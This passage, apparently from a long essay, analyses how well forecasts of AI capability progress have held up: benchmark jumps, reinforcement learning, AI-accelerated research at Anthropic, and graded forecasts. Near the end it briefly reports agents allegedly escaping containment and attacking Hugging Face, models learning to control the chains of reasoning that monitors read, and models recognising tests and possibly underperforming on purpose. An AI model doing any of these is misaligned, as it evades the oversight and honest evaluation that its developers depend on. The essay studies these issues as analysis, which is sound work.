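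The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the exception is evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere, because scores sped up only where developers had concentrated their training. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend.

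The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs. This also fits the reinforcement learning explanation, since better pretraining would presumably have helped more evenly across tasks. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. A computer can check the outcomes on both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, so their jumps occurred where this explanation predicts the largest gains.

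### Whether forecasters had left out reinforcement learning

Someone who extended the ECI's earlier trend in mid-2024 would have expected a gain of about 6 points a year. Developers already used reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, but a forecast based on that trend would not have accounted for the technique speeding up progress. Reinforcement learning, together with the extra inference compute, is therefore a good candidate for a neglected mechanism behind the 2024 break in the trend. Checking whether the case meets the other conditions requires a dated forecast with a range.

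The cause of the recent jumps was already well known when they happened. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, recall arguing in June 2025, a month before the first FrontierMath Tier 4 scores, that scaling up reinforcement learning was the critical path to further capabilities.

Others accepted the proposed cause but expected it to have a smaller effect. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had become less inclined to expect a rapid, massive increase in reinforcement learning on software tasks to produce progress well above trend. The writer considers the reply that earlier efforts used poor training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and that good ones would produce a large jump, but thinks this unlikely.

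The two views are compatible. Reinforcement learning could have supplied most of the gains after 2024 without pushing progress above the new, faster trend, and the public ECI scores roughly fit that account. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that the index would stay on trend and still have been astonished by the FrontierMath score. Informed forecasters had taken reinforcement learning into account before the jumps of 2025 and 2026, so if they went wrong, they underrated it or misjudged how far each benchmark was from the steep part of its curve.

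The change of setup on ARC-AGI-3 and the use of tools on Humanity's Last Exam are also known causes of benchmark jumps. Forecasters can't be expected to guess which setup a developer will use, but they can state which one they are assuming.

### Better data

Patel and Han's experiments are the best public evidence on the contribution of data. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A simple sum of their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so developers didn't generally need a particular recipe to benefit from better text.

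The gains multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or roughly 1.9 a year. At that average pace, effective compute would have slightly more than doubled in the 14 months between the two FrontierMath scores. That would help, but earlier trends already include gradual improvement of this kind. Data would need to have improved unusually fast in 2025 and 2026 to explain a departure from those trends, and the experiments end too early to show whether it did.

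They may also be a poor guide to the largest models. Patel and Han think small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text, while a big model may do better with a larger collection of lower average quality. Heavy filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it many times, and the repetition can hurt the model more than the filtering helps it.

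The figure for model improvements has the opposite problem. Much of the research on model design has gone into making large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable or within memory limits. Models trained with 10^19 operations don't run into those problems, so the 3.7 leaves out much of the value of that work. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), although the leading developers clearly use it.

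Forecasters knew that data mattered, and those who extrapolate from small models usually hold the data fixed on purpose. This is an omission only when someone applies the forecast to a model trained on different data. Nobody has shown that such an omission caused any of the three jumps.

Data and reinforcement learning are also harder to separate than this division suggests. The argument about poor training environments concerns data quality in post-training, so experiments on pretraining text cannot settle it.

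### AI help with AI research

The main evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

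Their public measurement uses AECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

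METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The basis for this guess is mostly secret. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

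Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of an August 2026 document, it said that the speed-up from AI was substantial but had not reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both estimates come from Anthropic's data, so they are not independent.

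#### One speed-up for each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one that OpenAI had already gone through, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning. The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI, whose models then led the field, sped up. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI help had been added to the earlier gains from reasoning, the frontier might be expected to move four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, each company sped up once, by a similar factor.

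Epoch AI's public scores broadly support this description. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the series ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead, so the result depends heavily on one model.

The timing doesn't fit nostalgebraist's explanation well, however. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above the version from four months earlier. Over the next seven months, the company's best score rose at a rate of only about 9 points a year, and the lasting acceleration began well after the company released that model. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic didn't scale up reinforcement learning heavily until late 2025, but no public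 figures show when it did.

Anthropic gave METR data that could help settle this, including separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to METR's description quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which counts against the simplest version of nostalgebraist's idea. This may not rule out a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or better training environments, since neither requires total compute to grow faster.

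Another possible cause is a larger class of model. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a substantial jump at Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by the public models alone, only Mythos might have been unusual, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump.

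#### How much help would be needed

The reinforcement learning and AI explanations could both be right, but for different months. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the report to mean that AI is the main reason progress has stayed fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

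Cotra also calculates how much AI must be helping if METR is right. Capability progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of the original pace and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Her simple model weights labour and experiments equally, so the rate of software improvement varies with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she puts the figure at roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

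That agreement is weak support, because staff estimates are informal and modest changes to her assumptions would change the result a lot. Her argument also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI help would have to grow just to keep progress on a faster straight line. Anthropic's recent trend could therefore be straight, as nostalgebraist emphasizes, and still be compatible with AI help.

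More direct measurements give conflicting results. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, but the estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. In July 2026, METR (2026) reported early results from a contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, METR estimated their "expenditure horizon" at between zero and $3,000, a poor result. The contest tests agents working alone, whereas most of the help at Anthropic presumably goes to people who direct the agents and check their work.

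#### A cause that forecasters knew

Forecasters have discussed AI help with research for years, so it is hard to call it an omitted cause. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range. If METR is right, Greenblatt included the correct cause but underestimated its effect. This is uncertain, because METR's alternative analyses go as low as 1.1, and its estimate covers all causes of the acceleration, while Greenblatt's may have covered only AI.

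The assessment also provides little evidence about two of the three benchmark jumps, because it concerns Anthropic, and the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 scores belong to OpenAI's models. Of the three, only Claude Fable 5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam could have come from Anthropic's faster research.

### Failures that high scores hide

A forecaster also has to decide whether a high score means that a model can do the task or do it dependably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google, addresses this with 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

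Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a question only if a model was right on repeated tries and on close variants of it. The average for the best five models fell to 86%, another example of the all-or-nothing effect. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors were independent, it would be right five times in a row about 86% of the time. A real model probably fails on some questions nearly every time and on others hardly ever, so this calculation shows only that a small error rate can produce a gap of this size.

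Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how hard a problem a model can solve but hide its failures on simple ones. A score of 97.6% on FrontierMath is good evidence that a model can solve extremely hard problems when someone sets them out clearly and checks the answers, but not that it will never fail on a simple one. Conversely, a test built from known failures makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy questions.

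Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. More inference compute had therefore left in place a weakness that most people don't have. A forecast that a model will improve on mathematics because it has more time to reason may be correct without indicating whether the model will misread a simple picture.

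## How human forecasters of AI progress have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months was a fairly good guess.

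### A forecaster who named the causes

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the tools that let models work as agents would keep driving progress through 2028. All four have done so up to now, but his numbers were too low.

He made his formal forecasts from August 2025, as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters expected even less.

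Both results fell outside Todd's ranges, so they meet the first two conditions for a neglected mechanism. They fail the third, because he had named the main causes in advance. Other forecasters also knew about these causes. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), published the month he joined the panel, reports that experts and superforecasters thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply.

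Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, but at low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

The FrontierMath scores support this diagnosis. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later. If every question is equally hard, that is a gain of about 3.5 units under the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses for its index of mathematical ability. Over the next nine months, the score rose to 94%, a gain of another 3.1 units at a pace only about a fifth faster. Someone who had extended the 2025 pace in these units would have expected roughly 90% by September 2026.

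Todd didn't yet have the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest had asked 421 people to forecast it, and their median was 40%, higher than Todd later predicted for 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual score as 40.7%.

### Forecasts of task length

Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. One of his examples is METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, LEAP's panelists forecast what this would be at the end of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published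 a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which still looked about right in October.

The experts' median implies one doubling every seven months, close to the average pace between 2019 and 2025. They seem to have applied the long-run rate after the pace had already increased, although a median can't show how each panelist reasoned.

In January 2026, when the best model could manage tasks of about five hours at a 50% success rate, Cotra forecast what that time horizon would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that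 the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

She may have overcorrected. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original median. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then. The estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

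Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another forecast that underestimated agent tools. Its writer had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but came to expect faster progress after seeing how much very large tasks benefited from better scaffolding, the software that runs a model as an agent.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

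The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction in their own scenario with events and found that, overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note raising this to about 75%.

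These figures depend on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the range at 70 to 90%. By then it had stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the clearest misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Some of the apparent improvement may come from dropping old predictions.

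The forecasters explain two other misses. They overestimated how much AI would speed up programming, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025. Their published graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model they had meant to plot.

Progress slower than the *AI 2027* scenario is also a smaller forecasting failure than it sounds. Todd points out that the scenario described the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Lifland's model put the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer in December 2028, but he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for factors the model might leave out, and he now thinks the later date looks better. Both writers have since moved their forecasts earlier in response to new evidence. AI Futures Project's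 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The people who answered AI Digest's survey had similar views. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They overestimated progress in some forecasts and underestimated it in others, though such a group might be expected to exaggerate.

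| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave for their forecasts, Epoch AI guesses that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because people relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Forecasters also expected companies to withhold high scores, which would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. This second mistake was about what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

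The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. People argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that developers were competing on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

The same people forecast $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

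### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

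The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds results for three benchmarks. Across these and the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology can't explain the low probabilities. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

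Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but not clearly more accurate than the rule. Many of the 38 questions with known answers were easy for the rule to predict because they concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Forecasts about unsolved problems were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known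 answers and having new insights.

Forecasters were still surprised when the result was only months away. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they too have underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. The misses are not independent, because a period of faster progress makes every forecast that assumed the old pace fail together. A long list of misses may therefore reflect a single error that many people shared.

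### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which put human-level AI in about the 2050s. She used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing power such a system would need, then estimated how soon developers would have it. She counted effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Better algorithms raise that efficiency, so algorithmic progress was one of her inputs.

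Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Bio Anchors and a later version by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap would leave the forecast too low by a factor of more than 200.

Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Cotra had estimated it at about 30% a year, but the data showed about 200%, a threefold improvement every year. Both forecasts also did not account at all for developers training their models for longer, but this omission mattered less. By these figures, the error about algorithms accounts for a factor of 2.3 a year and everything else for about 1.3.

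When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, it predicted human-level AI in 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but nobody knows yet whether it is right. The rates in Bio Anchors were clearly wrong, and its date is in doubt but not yet disproved.

Cotra wrote at the time that she had worked less on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching that system was an easy task by 2019. She also assumed slower progress than the study had found, because nobody can directly optimize the training of a system that doesn't exist yet.

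A commenter on the article suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked respectable again. The commenter's evidence is that she later shortened her forecast as opinion around her was moving the same way, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

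Alexander answered that she had little choice about the number, because there was hardly any research on the subject. The image study partly supports him. A halving every 16 months means growth of about 68% a year, so even without her reduction the rate would have been far below 200%. The commenter replied that Cotra's later revision had shortened the forecast by changing about five other things, so she did have room to adjust. The revision shows that she could have reached a different date in 2020, but it doesn't show that pressure stopped her. The commenter conceded that such a claim is worryingly hard to disprove.

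Two critics identified the forecast's weak point, its estimate of algorithmic progress, early on. nostalgebraist remarked on how little research supported it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had entered key inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as many forecasters now expect.

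### Seeing it coming afterwards

After a missed forecast is explained, people often feel that they should have known, and *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that they are sometimes right. Its writer overestimated how much lockdowns would change the course of Covid because he forgot that frightened people stay at home without being ordered to. He also didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm people who had ignored AI until then. He thinks he focused on a single measure, such as infections or model ability, and never asked how the world would react as it rose.

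These omissions are real, but they concern how society responds to a technology rather than what the technology can do. The writer raises the objection that his feeling may be hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it. He concedes that no one could fairly be expected to have described today's language models before GPT-2 appeared in 2019.

A commenter had predicted one of the developments that the post said nobody seemed to have foreseen. He had argued in a 2015 paper, and again in 2018, that companies would have financial reasons to release increasingly capable AI, which would make plans to keep it locked away irrelevant. Few people had noticed. Another reader admitted owning the book that contained the 2018 argument but not having reached it, in chapter 22.

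A claim made only after the event is much weaker evidence than a forecast made before it. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* appeared after the olympiad result and argues that it could have been predicted from METR's software tasks, called HCAST. The calculation starts from a time horizon of 20 minutes for o3, which was three months old. It adds six months because companies have models before the public does, and assumes that the time horizon in mathematics doubles every three months. Three doublings over those nine months give 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem.

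With a doubling time of four months, which the post uses for machine-learning tasks, the result falls to 95 minutes. Removing the six-month allowance as well reduces it to 34 minutes, which makes a gold medal look unlikely. Each of the post's assumptions is defensible, but its writer already knew the outcome when choosing them. Nobody in the 2022 tournament could have done this calculation, because METR only began publishing time horizons in 2025.

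### Omitted causes and wrong rates

The table sorts 14 missed forecasts of AI capabilities or of the inputs that produce them. A forecast counts as a miss if the result clearly differed from it or if forecasters had given that result less than a 10% chance. The table leaves out Cotra's forecast for 2026 because the year isn't over.

| Main error | Forecasts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rate or value for a known factor | Todd on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and Millennium Problems; LEAP on time horizons; AI Digest's survey on Cybench; *AI 2027* on coding speed-up; Bio Anchors on effective compute | 7 |
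| Calculation error | *AI 2027* on time horizons | 1 |
| Omitted cause | None | 0 |
| No established explanation | *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified; AI Digest's survey on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld; the 2022 tournament on the olympiad; the 2024 researchers and the 2026 forecasters on unsolved mathematics | 6 |

Half of the misses are consistent with a wrong rate or value. None seems to be mainly the result of an omitted cause, although Bio Anchors contains a smaller omission. Six misses are unexplained, so omitted causes could be the main explanation for at most 43% of the misses in these records.

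The count is only a rough guide, because these are forecasts that someone chose to write about, and several of them share one underlying error about the pace of AI progress since 2024. Most of the explanations come from people looking back at their own mistakes or guessing at the reasons for other people's, so the explanations are prone to hindsight bias. Todd's has a little more support than the others because his later forecast of time horizons did better after he changed his method.

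A forecast can also get the rate of progress wrong because it left out a mechanism. Forecasters who extended a slow trend in 2022 left out reasoning models, which didn't exist yet. By 2025 these models were known, so anyone who used the same trend then was misjudging the size of their effect. Early forecasts are therefore the most likely to have neglected a mechanism. The olympiad forecast is the best candidate, since people made it two years before the first reasoning models appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the forecasters' probabilities but not their reasoning, and it doesn't test whether allowing for such models would have raised the 2.3%.

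## What a forecast made before training should account for

Most forecasters whose errors have been explained knew the right causes but misjudged their rates. A good forecast therefore needs accurate rates as well as a complete list of causes.

Governments have reason to want a forecast before training starts. Regulators can track the scarce chips and energy needed to train larger models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that scaling laws also gave regulators a rough idea of what those models could do, so they could prepare for the risks.

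Testing the finished model may come too late to prevent harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. According to The Rupture Brief, the state says that in July hundreds of agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. If the allegations are right, a check before release could not have prevented the harm, because it happened while the model was still being tested.

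### Naming what the forecast holds fixed

OpenAI's and Meta's forecasts from smaller models were accurate for a fixed training method and test procedure, without tools. If a forecaster doesn't state such conditions, readers can't tell later whether the forecast failed. For example, a prediction that GPT-6.2 Astra would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been about 15 points too high for the standard setup and 15 points too low for the setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

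A forecast should also account for the training data, since Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal ability only when they learn from the same data. It should also account for the index used to measure capability. Anthropic built its index, AECI, by adding its own benchmarks to Epoch AI's method. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the group's work, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be converted directly.

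### Gains after pretraining: the case of o3

OpenAI's o3 shows how much a forecast can miss if it accounts only for pretraining. The following forecast can be reconstructed from figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, though nobody is known to have made it.

OpenAI did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 to reason at length. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. A straight line through the two models gives a gain of about 0.36 points for each 0.001 drop in loss. The loss of o3 was only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, so on that line o3 would score less than a point above GPT-4o.

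| Basis of the forecast | Predicted AECI score for o3 | Error against the actual 149 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss alone | 127.7 | 21.3 too low |
| Pretraining loss, plus o1's gain over GPT-4o | 143.2 | 5.8 too low |

On this line, a model would need a loss of about 0.842 to score 149, far below anything OpenAI had reported by then.

The second row adds the 15.5 points that separated o1 from GPT-4o at the same loss. Including this neglected cause removes almost three quarters of the error. The rest remains because the forecast assumes that o3 would gain no more from post-training and inference compute than o1 did. A forecaster who relied instead on Google's first attempt at a reasoning model, which gained about one point on Epoch AI's similar scale, would still have been about 20 points too low.

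The reconstruction is crude. A straight line always fits two models exactly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. The losses are also rounded to a few thousandths, but that rounding can't account for 21 points.

A forecast needs an allowance for later gains, and its size depends on how much compute the developer plans to use. OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME, the mathematics competition, show scores rising from roughly 20% to 80% when the model used about 100 times as much inference compute. The slope for reinforcement learning compute was about half as steep, so if both trends held, the same gain from training would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Assuming that the model will use reinforcement learning, without specifying how much, is too vague to support a numerical forecast.

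### The chance that the forecast itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues' formula for allowing for a flawed argument needs an estimate of how likely the argument is to be sound. Ord and colleagues break that estimate into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A forecast's argument is sound only if its theory is adequate, its model is adequate and its calculations are correct. A forecaster who is 95% confident of each of these should be only 86% confident that the argument is sound. If the forecast gives a 90% range that takes all three for granted, the true chance that the outcome falls inside it is probably lower.

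The calculations in a forecast deserve less trust than people tend to give them. In hospital studies, the rate of dosing errors is about 1 to 2%, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. At that rate, a forecast with 100 such calculations has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

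A forecast's range should widen downwards as well as upwards, because results can also fall short, as the low yield of the Koon shot showed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after years in which larger pretraining runs had brought consistent gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the model was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.5 has the higher AECI score, 137 against the 133 that oaoage gives for Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A forecast can therefore be about right on general ability but too optimistic about the task that customers care about most.

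A correct benchmark forecast can also overstate practical usefulness. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

### A second line of argument

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a risk estimate with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. No argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed, so some risk always remains. Ord and colleagues think this remaining risk is acceptable when it is small enough relative to the stakes.

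Independent forecasts are hard to get. Arup's two design teams agreed on the Millennium Bridge because they shared an assumption, and forecasts based on two AI trends can be wrong together in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. A forecaster who had extended both older trends would have made two forecasts that agreed with each other and were both too low.

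An argument based on the model's internal workings would be more independent than another curve fitted to scores. Howe's warning signal for induction is an example, but it covers only one simple ability and appears only once training is under way. Before training, forecasters who want a second argument mostly have to use past trends, small experiments and expert judgement. These share many assumptions, so agreement between them justifies less extra confidence than the 1% figure suggests.

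### Testing during training and after release

A forecast made before training describes a plan, and developers change their plans. They also keep finding new ways to use a model after finishing it. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that users may find dangerous abilities that the UK government's AI safety institute missed when it tested that model before release, because users have far more time and will benefit from elicitation methods that don't exist yet. The post also infers that the institute had only shallow access and could not, for example, switch off the model's refusals.

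A little extra training can make a large difference to what a model can do. In April 2026, METR researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of instruction-following examples. On tasks unlike those examples, the models could then control what they wrote in their chains of reasoning 8.8% of the time on average, up from 2.9%. This ability matters because developers read those chains to monitor what a model is doing. A test result from before the fine-tuning would no longer have been accurate after it.

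A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem most engineering measurements don't have. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor of METR examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake. This is mainly a problem for predicting behaviour, but it would also distort a capability measurement if a model deliberately did badly on tasks it judged to be dangerous.

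In their first safety frameworks, three companies set out when they would retest. They measured the growth between tests in effective compute.

| First framework | When the company would test again | Stated buffer before a danger threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | After each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2023 | After more than a twofold increase, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No number |
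| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim of every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", with no number |

Anthropic made its buffer larger than its testing interval so that a model that narrowly avoided setting off the alarm could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5. This works only if effective compute tracks dangerous ability closely enough for those factors to be meaningful, and o3 is a reason not to rely on that when the measure is based on pretraining. The tests every three months were meant to catch the gains that compute misses.

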